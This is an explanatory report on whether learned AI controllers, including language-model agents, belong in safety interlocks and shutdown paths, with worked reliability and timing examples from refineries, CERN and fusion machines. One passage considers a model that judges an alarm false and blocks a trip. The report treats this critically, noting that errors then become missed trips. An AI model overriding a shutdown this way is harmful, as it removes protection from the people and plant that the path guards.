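# Should learned AI controllers be allowed in safety interlocks and shutdown paths?

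## What safety interlocks and shutdown paths do

A safety interlock prevents or stops a hazardous action unless stated conditions are met. A microwave oven will not heat with its door open, and a particle accelerator will not produce a beam while someone is in the tunnel. The shutdown path is the chain that carries out such a function: a sensor, the link that carries its signal, the logic that decides, and the device that stops the machine. Chemical plants, oil platforms, railways and reactors all depend on such chains. Engineers have traditionally built the logic from relays or from short programs that a reviewer can read line by line. Trained models now help run some of the same machines, which raises the practical question of whether a model may also be part of the shutdown path, and whether the signals in that path may travel over ordinary networks.

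"Interlock" has a narrow and a wide sense. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses the narrow sense in its guidance, which distinguishes interlocks from trips. A trip puts the plant into a safe condition when a reading goes outside safe limits, and it normally stays in force until someone resets it. An interlock blocks a dangerous command before it takes effect and clears by itself. In the wide sense, an interlock covers both functions, and a trip is one activation of the shutdown path. Accelerator engineers mostly use the wide sense. For example, the *Conceptual Design Report of Super Tau-Charm Facility* (2025), for a collider planned in China, describes a personnel interlock that keeps people out of zones where the machine is producing radiation and prevents radiation while anyone remains inside.

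### One path, from sensor to valve

If the outlet of a closed tank is blocked while gas flows in, the pressure rises until the tank or its piping bursts. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes the shutdown path that oil and gas plants use to prevent this. A pressure transmitter on the tank sends an electrical signal to the logic solver, a controller reserved for safety functions. If the pressure passes a fixed "high-high" limit, which is above the "high" limit that only sounds an alarm, the logic solver switches off the current to a solenoid valve. This small, electrically operated valve controls the much larger shutdown valve on the inlet pipe. When the current stops, the solenoid valve changes position, which closes the shutdown valve and stops gas from entering the tank.

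The decision in the middle of this chain is a single comparison of a number with a limit. Anyone can check it on paper, and a technician can test it by applying pressure to the transmitter's tubing and watching the output.

Engineers deliberately use the loss of current to cause a trip, so that a power cut or a broken wire has the same effect as a command to shut down. Carrone (2016) calls this principle de-energise-to-trip in *Controls and Machine Protection Systems*. A spring closes the shutdown valve when the valve loses the power that holds it open. A transmitter that detects an internal fault can force its output outside the valid range, so that the logic solver can identify the reading as invalid. Engineers call such devices fail-safe, but this covers only faults that somebody foresaw, and a transmitter stuck at a normal reading still appears to be working.

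The closed valve is the tank's safe state, the condition in which the hazard is absent or tolerable. Some other equipment is not made safe by stopping. A nuclear plant must keep its cooling running, an aircraft must keep flying until it reaches an airport, and some chemical reactions must run to completion because interrupting them could start a runaway. Where the safe state needs continuing action, the shutdown path also depends on supplies of power and coolant, which HSE counts as part of the protective system. A new component that crashes can default to "off" in the tank's shutdown path, but not in an aircraft.

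### Demands, missed trips and spurious trips

A demand occurs when a real hazard requires a trip. Failing to act in time on a demand is a missed trip, which reliability engineers class as a dangerous failure. A trip without a demand is a spurious trip. *Introduction to Machine Protection* (Schmidt, 2016) gives a typical case from accelerators, in which a temperature sensor reads a wrong value and the interlock switches off a magnet's power supply, stopping the beam although nothing was at risk.

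Spurious trips mostly cost money, but they can also hurt people. An airbag that fires on an open road may make the driver lose control, and stopping and restarting a large plant without warning is hazardous. Fail-safe design causes more spurious trips because every power cut or broken wire triggers a shutdown. Schmidt plots the trade-off for a particle accelerator as a curve, with availability highest at a moderate level of protection. Without protection, accidents keep the machine out of service, and with too many interlocks it may never switch on. Much of the interest in trained models comes from the hope that they can improve this trade-off, giving fewer spurious trips for the same number of missed ones, or fewer missed trips for the same number of spurious ones.

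### Two layers, and two things to protect

Before the pressure reaches high-high, the control layer is already continuously adjusting valves to hold the tank at its working pressure, and it copes with most disturbances. The protection layer acts only when control has failed. Plants have both because some upsets are too large or too fast for the controller, and because the controller can cause the upset itself. HSE notes in *Functional safety* that engineers normally design process control systems to maximise production, not to prevent accidents, yet accidents often result from the failure of those systems. The protection layer must therefore have its own sensor, logic and final device, so that a fault in the controller cannot disable the protection as well.

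In practice there are more than two layers. An operator who hears the "high" alarm may correct the problem by hand before the shutdown system acts. HSE typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to do so one time in ten. After the shutdown valve, the next layer is a mechanical relief valve, which opens under pressure without any electronics, followed by the gas detectors and the emergency shutdown of the whole site.

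Some industries cannot separate control from protection. Lundteigen notes that in railway signalling and much machinery, the safety functions are part of normal operation because a failure of the ordinary function can immediately endanger people. The whole control system then has to meet the safety requirements.

Shutdown paths also differ in what they protect. Some protect equipment rather than people, and CERN's Large Hadron Collider uses different systems for the two. Each of the collider's two beams stores about 360 megajoules, which Schmidt compares to the energy of a 200-metre train at 155 kilometres per hour. A machine protection system monitors the magnets and the beam, and sends the beam into an absorber block when something goes wrong. Todd and Kwiatkowski (2016), in *Risk and Machine Protection for Stored Magnetic and Beam Energies*, stress that no law required CERN to build this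 system and that it is not the safety system. The access system protects people. If someone enters the tunnel during operation, it drives solid stoppers into the beam's path, which would badly damage the collider if the beam were still there. The designers accepted that damage in order to protect the person. They also wired the access system to the beam dump, which normally prevents the damage, but the protection of people does not depend on the dump working.

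A missed trip in machine protection can still be very expensive. One uncontrolled release of energy from the magnet circuits closed CERN's accelerators for over a year. But the laboratory bears that loss itself and can decide how much risk to accept, whereas regulators usually govern the protection of people. A trained model's success in protecting magnets is therefore not enough to qualify it for protecting people.

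### How reliable a path has to be

The international standard IEC 61508, on which most industries base their own rules, grades safety functions by how rarely they fail, using four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4. If a function faces at most one demand a year, as the tank's shutdown does, the standard uses PFD, the average probability that the function fails when a demand comes. For functions in frequent or continuous use, it uses PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour.

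| Level | PFD | Demands per missed trip | PFH (per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

Process plants mostly need only SIL 1 and 2, according to Lundteigen, because several protection layers share the work. Railway signalling needs SIL 4 because it alone sets the green light and moves the points. Functions that reduce risk by a factor of ten or less fall below the scale, and HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity* calls them "sub-SIL" or "non-SIL".

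For a single device the PFD is easy to work out. The failures that matter are the dangerous ones that nothing reveals, such as the transmitter stuck at a normal reading. They stay hidden until the next test or the next demand. Call their rate λ and the time between tests τ. The probability that such a failure is present at time *t* after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt as long as the number is small. It therefore climbs in a nearly straight line from zero just after one test to λτ just before the next, and its average is half the peak:

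PFD ≈ λτ / 2

With one hidden dangerous failure per million hours and a test every year (8,760 hours), the formula gives 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.0044. The device would miss roughly one demand in 230, which is SIL 2. Testing twice a year would halve the probability of a miss. The formula assumes that each test finds every hidden fault and that repair leaves the device as good as new, but real tests fall somewhat short of that.

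A path fails if any of its parts fails, so the probabilities of failure on demand (PFDs) of the sensor, logic solver and valve add up. Lundteigen's *Reliability and Safety Analysis* (2026) gives illustrative hidden-failure rates of 1 per million hours for a sensor, 0.1 for a logic solver and 3 for a valve. With one of each in series, tested yearly, the total PFD is about 0.018, which is only SIL 1. The valve accounts for nearly three quarters of the total and the logic solver for little more than 2 percent, so a trained model in place of the logic solver would replace the most dependable part. If the model caught 99 demands in 100, a good score in most uses of machine learning, it would add 0.01 by itself, more than twenty times the logic solver's contribution.

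Duplicating components lowers the PFD, but failures with a shared cause limit the benefit. Lundteigen's worked example has three sensors of which two must agree, one logic solver, and two valves of which either suffices. The PFD drops to 0.00075. (The text labels this SIL 2, but by its own table it is SIL 3.) The calculation then assumes that 5 percent of sensor failures and 10 percent of valve failures have a shared cause that affects all the copies at once, and the PFD rises to 0.0022, which is in SIL 2. Two copies of one trained model, fed the same input, would be an extreme case of a shared cause.

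This arithmetic suits parts that wear out. Carrone points out that software does not wear out. Its faults are there from the start and appear whenever the right conditions recur, so there is no wear rate to use for λ. For conventional software, engineers use the SIL mainly to set how rigorous the development must be. Whether anything comparable exists for a trained model is one of the harder questions in the subject.

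### What counts as a learned component

A learned component is one whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from explicit rules. The three kinds that come up in practice pose quite different problems for a shutdown path.

The simplest kind of learned controller is a frozen model, which no longer changes once it is in service. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and eight other agencies, reports that some modern industrial controllers already run small pre-trained models to spot anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state. Engineers can test a frozen model in the form in which it will run, but it can become less accurate as sensors age and operators alter the process, a problem called model drift. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen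 and Flehmig, 2024) proposes handling drift offline. When a monitor detects it, engineers retrain and re-verify the model away from the plant while the version in service stays frozen, then replace the old version with the new one.

A model that keeps learning in service adjusts itself to incoming data. This may keep it accurate as conditions change, but the model in use is no longer the one that passed last month's test. The PFD calculation relies on the assumption that a device stays in its tested condition until something breaks. That assumption doesn't hold for a model that changes itself, unless something else limits what the model can do.

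The third kind is the language-model agent, a program built around a large language model that takes actions as well as producing text. CISA notes that engineers usually build randomness into language models, so the same input can give different outputs. Its guidance says language models typically sit in a company's business networks, well away from the machinery, but some physics laboratories use them to operate equipment. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (2025) describes an assistant at the Advanced Light Source, a synchrotron in California whose control system exposes more than 230,000 variables. The assistant takes one typed request, finds the right variables, then writes and runs the script. It cut the preparation time for a multi-stage experiment by a factor of about a hundred. *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear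 Physics* (2026), a survey of the field, lists it as the first language-model-driven accelerator control system.

### The places it could occupy

Whether a learned component should be allowed in a shutdown path depends on what it does there. It could occupy any of four places.

1. *Running the machine, outside the protection layer.* The component is then a learned controller, and a separate path of conventional parts guards against its mistakes. *Lightfall* (2026), a control platform for synchrotron experiments, follows this pattern. Its language-model agent can start scans on request but has no safety role, and the device controllers and hardware safety systems beneath it refuse unsafe commands whether they come from the agent or from a person.

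2. *Sensing for the trip logic.* A trained model might look at a camera image and report whether a person is near a robot, leaving a fixed rule to stop the robot if so. The rule stays simple, but it can be no better than the report it receives. HSE treats every element that a safety function needs as part of the safety system, and a model in this position is plainly such an element.

3. *Deciding the trip.* Here the model takes the place of the comparison with high-high, or works beside it. It might weigh dozens of signals and act earlier than any single limit would. Myklebust and colleagues expect this only "in rare cases", and sketch an arrangement in which conventional logic limits the model's output and a simple backup can take over.

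4. *Blocking a trip.* The model judges that an alarm is false and holds the shutdown back. People already do something like this during maintenance, when control-room staff inhibit a path's output so that a sensor test does not stop production. IEC 61508 requires continuous monitoring of such bypasses, because the plant has no protection from that path while they last.

The first place is the least demanding, but a learned controller there can still affect safety. If it upsets the process more often, it creates more demands, and the number of missed trips grows in proportion. With a PFD of 0.0044, the tank's shutdown path would miss a trip about once in 2,300 years if a demand came every ten years, and about once in 230 years if one came every year. For a control system outside the safety system, HSE does not accept a claim of fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about eleven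 years. A company that wants to claim a lower rate for its learned controller has to treat it as a safety system and meet all the requirements for one.

In the third and fourth places, whether the model can add trips or block them matters as much as how accurate it is. If it can only add trips to those of a conventional path, the existing protection stays intact and the model's errors cause spurious trips, which have their own drawbacks. If it can block trips, any error on a real demand causes a missed trip, even when the sensor, the conventional logic and the valve all work.

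## How fast a shutdown must act, and whether a trained model can keep up

A trained model in a shutdown path uses some of the time available to act. A correct decision that arrives after the tank has burst counts as a missed trip. Before considering accuracy, an engineer therefore needs to know how much time the hazard allows and the longest the model can take.

### The time budget

Process safety time is the time between the start of a dangerous deviation and harm, if nothing acts. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a definition that this association of equipment users takes from IEC 61508, starts the clock at the failure in the process or its control system. Some of the time has gone before the shutdown path can respond, because the reading must first climb to the trip limit. The rest has to cover four steps and leave a margin:

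sensing + transmission + logic + actuation + margin ≤ process safety time − time to reach the trip limit

Other engineers start measuring at a different point. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, starts when the reading passes the trip limit. The car industry calls a similar quantity the fault-tolerant time interval, according to Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time*. On Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast*, the engineer Ed Marszal says that people have misused the process industry's term so badly that the committee for IEC 61511, that industry's version of the standard, is replacing it with "maximum equipment response time".

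*Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refining trade magazine PTQ, describes a case at a UK refinery. The plant sprays water into hot steam to cool it before it enters older pipes designed for 280°C. If the water fails, the pipe wall reaches that temperature in 6 minutes 56 seconds. The steam reaches the trip limit after 44 seconds. The designers added a five-minute delay to give the control system time to recover and avoid an unnecessary shutdown. That leaves 1 minute 12 seconds for the sensor, the logic and the valve to respond.

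The sensor and the shutdown valve account for most of the response time in such plants. PTQ lists typical values of 5 to 40 seconds for a temperature sensor in a protective pocket, up to 1.5 seconds for a logic solver, and 0.5 to 2 seconds per inch of valve size for a shutdown valve. A model that took a tenth of a second would add little to the total.

The margin exists because equipment slows with age. Valves stick, and deposits build up on sensors. A common rule of thumb says that the whole response should take less than half the time available. Dearden shows that this allows for a response that slows by about 7 percent a year, compounded, over ten years. Suppose the pressure in the gas tank needs 20 seconds to climb from high-high to the bursting point. When new, the transmitter takes 1 second, the link and logic solver together take 1 second, and the valve takes 8. The total of 10 seconds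 just satisfies the rule. Where a plant has no data of its own, Dearden suggests assuming that response times grow by 2 percent a year for sensors in clean service, 0.5 percent for logic and 7 percent for valves prone to fouling. After ten years the transmitter takes about 1.2 seconds, the link and logic solver 1.05 and the valve 16.1, or 18.4 in all. The path still works, with 1.6 seconds to spare. That leaves room for a model that adds 100 milliseconds, but not for one that usually adds 100 milliseconds and occasionally adds two seconds.

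For this reason, every term in the sum has to be a maximum. Under the Siemens instructions in ManualsLib's *Configuring the safety program*, engineers must always assume the longest response time, and it must be shorter than the process safety time. The OPC Foundation's *safety function response time* entry also includes errors or failures in the worst case. Sampling adds to the maximum too, because a controller that reads its inputs at fixed intervals can just miss a change and not start processing it until almost a whole interval later.

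### From minutes to microseconds

PIP2IT, a prototype accelerator that the US particle physics laboratory Fermilab assembled between 2014 and 2021, had a much faster shutdown than the refinery. Its machine protection system stopped the beam in under 10 microseconds when it detected heavy losses. *Experience with Machine Protection Systems at PIP2IT* (Warner, Austin and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps. Electronics measured how much beam was hitting the equipment, either directly or by comparing the current at two points along the line. They kept a running total in which old losses faded, roughly as heated metal cools, and withdrew permission for the beam when the total passed a fixed limit. For one narrow section of pipe the limit was 2 milliampere-microseconds, so a 2-milliampere beam striking it would reach the limit in 1 microsecond. The comparison then took 8 nanoseconds, the central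 logic up to 1 microsecond, and the chopper, a fast deflector near the ion source, another 150 nanoseconds. No part of this path was a trained model. The final device matters as much as the logic, because the current in a bending magnet, which could also stop the beam, took a fraction of a second to fall.

Fusion control systems mostly work in milliseconds. *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?* (Chen, Byun and colleagues, 2026) lists the time limits for trained models at DIII-D, a research reactor in San Diego, and the expected limit for ITER, the much larger reactor under construction in France. Most of these models steer the plasma rather than shut anything down, but the figures show how little of each control cycle is left for the model after sensing and actuation.

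| Machine and function | Role | Whole response | Decision alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP2IT: stop the beam after heavy loss | Protection | Under 10 µs | About 1 µs |
| DIII-D: predict bursts at the plasma's edge | Control | 2 ms | 0.2 ms |
| DIII-D: avoid tearing instabilities | Control | Under 10 ms | 0.6 ms |
| ITER: soften a sudden loss of the plasma (expected) | Protection | About 15 ms | About 5 ms |
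| UK refinery: shut off overheated steam | Protection | 72 s after the chosen delay | Up to 1.5 s (typical) |

Shutdown times for robots and other driven machines are also measured in milliseconds. The manufacturer SEW-Eurodrive tells its customers to add up the maximum response times of the sensor, the safety controller and the drive. The total determines how far away a person must be when the stop begins, because someone walking at 1.6 metres per second comes 16 centimetres closer every tenth of a second.

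A trained model can also gain time by predicting. Chen and colleagues cite work that uses 128 microseconds of measurements to forecast the edge bursts about 8 milliseconds ahead. That warning is barely long enough to power the coils that suppress the bursts. A limit on a single reading can trigger only after the reading has moved, so a model that correctly forecasts the trouble can be slower than the comparison it replaces.

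### Three meanings of "deterministic"

People who want to keep trained models out of shutdown paths often say that AI is non-deterministic, which can mean that it lacks any of three properties. A component is repeatable if the same input always gives the same output, has bounded timing if its answer always arrives within a known limit, and is foreseeable if people can work out in advance what it will do. A component can have any of these properties without the others. *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports controlled experiments on a shared chip in which the first two, stable outputs and reliable timing, were independent.

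A frozen neural network is a fixed list of multiplications and additions, so it can give the same output every time it receives the same input. Wu, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Development of a real-time FPGA-based CNN trigger operating on full-granularity calorimeter images*, using a network that picks out rare particle decays for KOTO, a physics experiment in Japan. They ran 100,000 events through two simulations of the network's circuit and then through the circuit itself, and all three gave identical outputs for every event.

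Language models often give different outputs for the same prompt. Part of this variation comes from built-in randomness, which the user can usually switch off. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that even then, the text can differ depending on whether the computer processes the prompt alone or in a batch with others. This happens because of rounding. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing, but adding the two fours first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors add numbers in an order that depends on the batch size, so the last digits of the model's word scores shift. This can change which word the model produces when two candidates are nearly tied.

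*The Token Not Taken* (2026) adds that hosted services batch a customer's prompt with those of other customers without telling them, although the same computation can be deterministic when the input shape is fixed. In practice the differences are rare. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that answers to thousands of fixed-seed requests to OpenAI's service diverged at only a few positions. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a way to make the outputs repeatable. The variation therefore comes from how a provider runs the model, and engineers can remove it by giving up some speed or convenience.

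Foreseeability is much harder to achieve. Anyone can say what the comparison with high-high will do at every possible pressure, but nobody can say what the KOTO network, with its 109,025 parameters, will do for every possible input. To save space on the chip, Wu and colleagues shortened the registers that hold running sums, after checking that the shorter ones gave exactly the same outputs on 20,000 events. In a later test of 100,000 events, six sums overflowed and wrapped round, as a car's mileage counter does when it passes its highest reading. The score, which runs from 0 to 1, changed by as much as 0.91. The same six errors would occur, on time, on every run. At a rate of six in 100,000, a check on 20,000 events has about a 30 percent chance of including no such event.

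That was a fault in the arithmetic, and longer registers fixed it. Trained networks also fail in ways that longer registers can't fix. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) lists wrong outputs when a network meets objects absent from its training data, and confident errors after changes to the input too small for a person to notice. Conventional programs also behave in ways their programmers didn't expect, but a reviewer can read the code and find the branch responsible. The objection to AI in shutdown paths is much stronger if it is that the AI's behavior is hard to foresee, rather than that it is "non-deterministic".

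### Worst-case execution time

The hardware mainly determines whether a model's running time has an upper bound. This bound is the worst-case execution time, the longest a computation can take on a given processor. Engineers can run the program many times and record the slowest run, which is easy but shows only that the worst case is at least that long. Alternatively, they can analyse the program without running it. They find every path through the code, the maximum number of times each loop can repeat, and the longest each instruction can take, then add up the times along the longest path.

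Ordinary software makes the analysis difficult because the number of steps depends on the data. A simple neural network is easier to analyse because it does the same multiplications for every input. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) uses this property for aircraft. It describes a tool from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and Airbus that turns a frozen network into plain C code, after which a second program computes an upper limit on each layer's running time. For an image network modelled on the well-known GoogLeNet design, the limits add up to 29 billion processor cycles, which would take 29 seconds even at a billion cycles per second. Spreading the work over four cores reduces the total by only 8 percent, because two large layers have to run one after the other. A valid limit can therefore still be too long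 to be useful for a fast machine.

The analysis also needs an accurate description of the processor, which is its weak point for modern chips. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues ran their network on a four-core chip that the analysis program did not support, so they computed the limits for a different chip. They added a margin for cores competing for memory but did not study the effect itself. On the four-core chip, one layer took far longer than usual in one of ten measurements.

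### A chip with nothing else to do

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for one task. When a network has the chip to itself, each multiplication happens in a fixed place on a fixed clock cycle, with no operating system or other program to delay it. Before Wu and colleagues built the KOTO network, their design software calculated a maximum of 4,351 clock cycles, or 21.8 microseconds. The finished circuit took 3,586 cycles, or 17.9 microseconds. With the time to assemble the image and estimates for moving data in and out, the total is 25.9 microseconds, against a limit of 32. The method of bounding the delay would be the same in a shutdown path, although a late answer in KOTO would lose physics data without hurting anyone.

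Making a network faster on such chips can reduce its accuracy. Processing the KOTO image in its original layout would have taken an estimated 312 microseconds. Folding it into a smaller grid cut this to 21.8 microseconds but raised the share of unwanted events that the network let through from 0.10 to 0.77 percent. Smaller networks are faster still. *The Neural Network First-Level Hardware Track Trigger of the Belle II Experiment* (2024) describes another network that selects physics data and has about 300 nanoseconds for its entire chain of calculations.

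### Ordinary processors, and Fermilab's 2023 network

*Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey, reports that a neural network usually takes milliseconds to run on an ordinary processor and nanoseconds to microseconds on an FPGA. Chen and colleagues ran small models in far less than a millisecond by compiling them for a single core of DIII-D's real-time computers. Their smallest model, with 3,000 parameters, produced its output within 3.6 microseconds in 99 percent of cycles and took at most 5.3 microseconds during the run.

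Other programs running on the processor can affect response time more than the model does. In another test, the same group ran a model of 160,000 parameters a thousand times per second. On an otherwise idle core, it never took longer than 335 microseconds. With four other programs competing for the core, it missed 19,935 of 20,000 deadlines, and the typical answer came after 5.3 seconds. The researchers then gave the model real-time priority, which makes the operating system run it ahead of the other programs. It missed no deadlines, and the slowest answer took 343 microseconds. The idle-core run lasted 2 seconds and the other two lasted 20 seconds each, all on random inputs, so the slowest times observed do not prove an upper limit.

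An earlier system at Fermilab shows how a good average can hide this problem. Two accelerators there, the Main Injector and the Recycler, share a tunnel, and when the 260 monitors along it detect lost beam, it is not obvious which machine is losing it. In *ML-based Real-Time Control at the Edge*, Shi, Ogrenci and colleagues (2023) built a network to tell them apart, running on a board that combines an FPGA with a Linux processor. They built it for control, to help reduce losses, but a fast answer would also let the laboratory trip the right machine sooner. The monitors deliver new readings every 3 milliseconds, and the network had to answer within that time; it took 1.74 milliseconds on average.

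That average is little help in judging whether the network would be fit for a shutdown path. The measured times ran from 1.73 to 2.27 milliseconds, with 99.97 percent below 1.9. The FPGA accounted for 1.57 milliseconds of the average, and its time is easy to bound. The slowest runs probably came from the Linux side, where Shi and colleagues suspected the operating system's scheduling. Even the slowest run left 0.73 milliseconds to spare, but the measurements exclude sending the result over Ethernet. They also start only once the readings are in memory, and a loss that begins just after one set of readings waits up to 3 milliseconds for the next. The system met its requirement as a control aid, but nobody had shown a worst-case time for the whole path.

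### Shared graphics processors

Graphics processors (GPUs) run most large models, but a small controller can run faster on a single processor core. A GPU gets its speed from working on many inputs at once, and a controller supplies one at a time, so copying the data and starting each calculation take longer than the arithmetic. The 3,000-parameter model that took 3.6 microseconds on a processor core took 28 on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU, and 69 in its slowest cycle. Chen and colleagues found the single core faster for every model up to 185,000 parameters, though larger models did benefit from the GPU.

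When all of DIII-D's test models shared one A100 GPU, they missed 39,321 deadlines, even though the researchers had given the urgent models priority. The GPU cannot interrupt a calculation once it has started, so small models had to wait for large ones. Merging all the models that run at the same rate into one program eliminated the misses, but the fastest group then took 823 microseconds, four times the limit for predicting edge bursts. A lighter load could also cause misses. When the researchers moved the small models to a CPU core, the GPU sometimes lowered its clock speed between bursts of work, and one of the large models missed 112 of 36,000 deadlines, 104 of them at the lower speed.

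Stricter separation between models that share a GPU makes their timing more predictable. Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026), in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, divided an A100 into hardware partitions and ran a model in each. Medium-sized models then missed almost no deadlines, but large ones still missed some when the neighbouring model was busy. On a small GPU board of the kind used in robots and vehicles, the power limit cut the clock speed to about half and undid much of the separation. Martín and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot guarantee complete predictability in every case. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Dependency and Parallelism*, derive a safe upper limit on the running time of GPU tasks by fixing the order in which the parts of each task run. A bound is therefore possible where the designers control everything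 that runs on the GPU. However, Nesti and colleagues note that makers of AI software and hardware usually optimise for the average case rather than the worst case.

### Language models on someone else's computers

A hosted language model adds several delays that the plant's engineers cannot limit or observe. The request crosses outside networks, waits in a queue and is batched with other customers' requests. The model then produces its answer one piece at a time, and answers vary in length. Published measurements that could support a worst-case figure are hard to find, and the provider would not be obliged to meet one month's figure in the next. Typical answers may arrive well within the refinery's 72 seconds, but the worst case must also fit within that budget. For a beam or a robot, even the typical time would be far too long.

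A simple timer can limit the damage from a late answer on any hardware. If the model has not answered by the deadline, the timer trips the machine, just as a broken wire does in a de-energise-to-trip circuit. Provided that stopping is safe, this limits how long the shutdown path can take, even if the model itself has no time limit. Late answers become spurious trips, which can be frequent when the model makes many decisions per second. Fermilab's network had to make 320 decisions per second. With a timer set at 1.9 milliseconds, the 0.03 percent of answers that came later would have stopped the accelerator about once every ten seconds.

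## Why ordinary network links are not trusted with shutdown signals

A shutdown signal often has to travel some distance to the valve, motor or beam dump that acts on it, and the cheapest route is usually an existing network. Ordinary networks suit files and web pages, which are just as useful half a second late, but their design does not guarantee that a message will arrive by a given time.

### What a link can do to a message

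Suppose the gas tank's transmitter sends its pressure reading to the logic solver every 10 milliseconds over the plant's Ethernet. *Industrial communication networks* (IEC 61784-3, 2024), the international standard for safety messages on industrial networks, lists eight things that can go wrong with such messages.

| Error | Typical cause | Possible effect at the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | A switch runs out of memory and drops the message | The high reading never arrives |
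| Delay | The message queues behind a large file | The high reading arrives after the tank has burst |
| Repetition | A sender resends something that had already arrived | An old, normal reading counts as new |
| Wrong order | Two messages take different routes | A normal reading overwrites the high one that followed it |
| Corruption | Electrical noise or bad memory flips some bits | A high reading turns into a normal one |
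| Insertion | A stray message enters the stream | The logic solver uses a reading that does not belong there |
| Wrong address | A device delivers to the wrong receiver | The logic solver receives another tank's pressure |
| Masquerade | An ordinary message happens to look like a safety message | Maintenance data counts as a pressure reading |

Different links are prone to different problems. Wi-Fi devices share a radio channel and wait for a gap before transmitting, so delays grow with the traffic around them. USB bulk transfers resend damaged data but have no guaranteed timing, while isochronous transfers have reserved time slots but never resend. A message broker is a server that passes messages on to subscribers, and a backlog in its queue can delay later messages. MQTT, a common broker protocol, can deliver a message at most once, which allows loss, or at least once, which allows repetition.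 It can also deliver exactly once, but this needs more exchanges and so takes longer. The tool protocols of AI agents, such as the Model Context Protocol, run over web connections or local channels between programs, so they are subject to the same delays as those links.

Most of these systems resend lost messages, which makes delivery more likely but its timing less predictable. Under TCP, the protocol beneath most web traffic, the receiver acknowledges what it gets, and the sender resends anything not acknowledged in time. By default, Linux waits at least 200 milliseconds before resending a lone message and doubles the wait after each failure. If the network loses the first three copies, the fourth leaves at least 1.4 seconds after the first. In that time, a person walking towards a robot covers more than two metres.

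TCP also delivers data in order, so when a reading is lost, newer ones wait until it has been resent. A shutdown path needs only the latest pressure reading, so it has no use for a lost one once the next has arrived. Safety protocols therefore send a fresh value at short, regular intervals and don't try to recover old ones.

### A wire that trips when the current stops

The traditional shutdown link is a loop of wire carrying a current that holds the shutdown valve open. The loop passes through the emergency-stop button, the door switches and the contact of the pressure switch. If any contact opens, the current stops and the valve closes, a design called de-energise-to-trip. The loop carries no messages and has no addresses, queues or software. Its delay is that of the relays and the valve.

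Hard wiring can also fail dangerously. If the wire touches another live conductor, current can keep flowing after the contact has opened, so designers add a second, separate loop or use test pulses. The larger drawback is cost, because each loop needs its own cable and carries only a single yes-or-no signal. The loop also provides little information about which contact opened. Copper links have limited range, about 1.2 kilometres in CERN's beam interlock, and *The Consolidation of the CERN Beam Interlock System* (Johnson, Martin et al.) explains that longer links need optical fibre.

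### The LHC's beam interlock

CERN built its own link for the Large Hadron Collider. *Machine Protection, Interlocks and Availability* (Apollonio, Baer and colleagues, 2017) describes simulations in which one of the collider's 362-megajoule beams bored through 20 metres of copper. The graphite blocks at the end of the dump lines were the only parts of the collider that could withstand the full beam.

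*Machine Protection and Interlock Systems for Circular Machines* (Schmidt, 2016) describes the fastest way a circulating beam could fail in CERN's 26.7-kilometre ring, other than through a fault in the pulsed "kicker" magnets. If power was cut to a group of non-superconducting magnets near two of the experiments, the beam would begin to drift sideways. Within about ten turns, or 0.9 milliseconds, particles lost from it could damage the collimators, the blocks that trim the beam's edges. CERN therefore required the protection system to detect such a failure and remove the beam in less than a millisecond.

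CERN's quickest beam loss monitors needed 40 microseconds to detect a problem. Sending the signal, waiting for a deliberate gap in the beam so that the kicker magnets could switch on while no particles were passing through, and steering the whole beam out then took at most three turns around the ring, or about 270 microseconds. Some kicker faults cause damage in less than three turns, which is too fast for any signal, so CERN relied on absorber blocks placed in the path of the stray beam.

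*Fibre Monitoring System for the Beam Permit Loops at the LHC* (2015) describes an interlock with seventeen controllers connected by optical fibre. A generator sent two continuous signals for each beam, at 9.375 and 8.375 megahertz, in opposite directions round the ring. Each controller received permits from the equipment near it, such as magnet supplies and vacuum gauges, and passed the signals on only if every permit was present. The dump system fired when the signals disappeared, so a cut fibre also dumped the beam.

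CERN used custom electronics because, as Apollonio and colleagues explain, no industrial product could react fast enough over the distances involved. Light in glass fibre takes about 130 microseconds to go round the ring, so distance alone uses much of the time available. Sending the signal in both directions helps because one copy never has to travel more than half the ring. With an industrial safety network that exchanges messages every 10 milliseconds, the beam would go round 112 times between messages. As a design rule, Schmidt also advises against relying on complex software that runs under an operating system and needs the general computer network. The LHC controllers made their decision in simple programmable logic chips.

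Johnson and colleagues report that CERN's original beam interlock system had no missed trip in almost 15 years of operation. Its replacement has the same targets of fewer than one missed trip per 1,000 years and fewer than one spurious trip per year, according to Romera, Bolton and colleagues in *Design Considerations for CERN's Second-Generation Beam Interlock System*. That record is consistent with the first target but covers far too short a period to confirm it, so CERN also relies on analysing how each component can fail.

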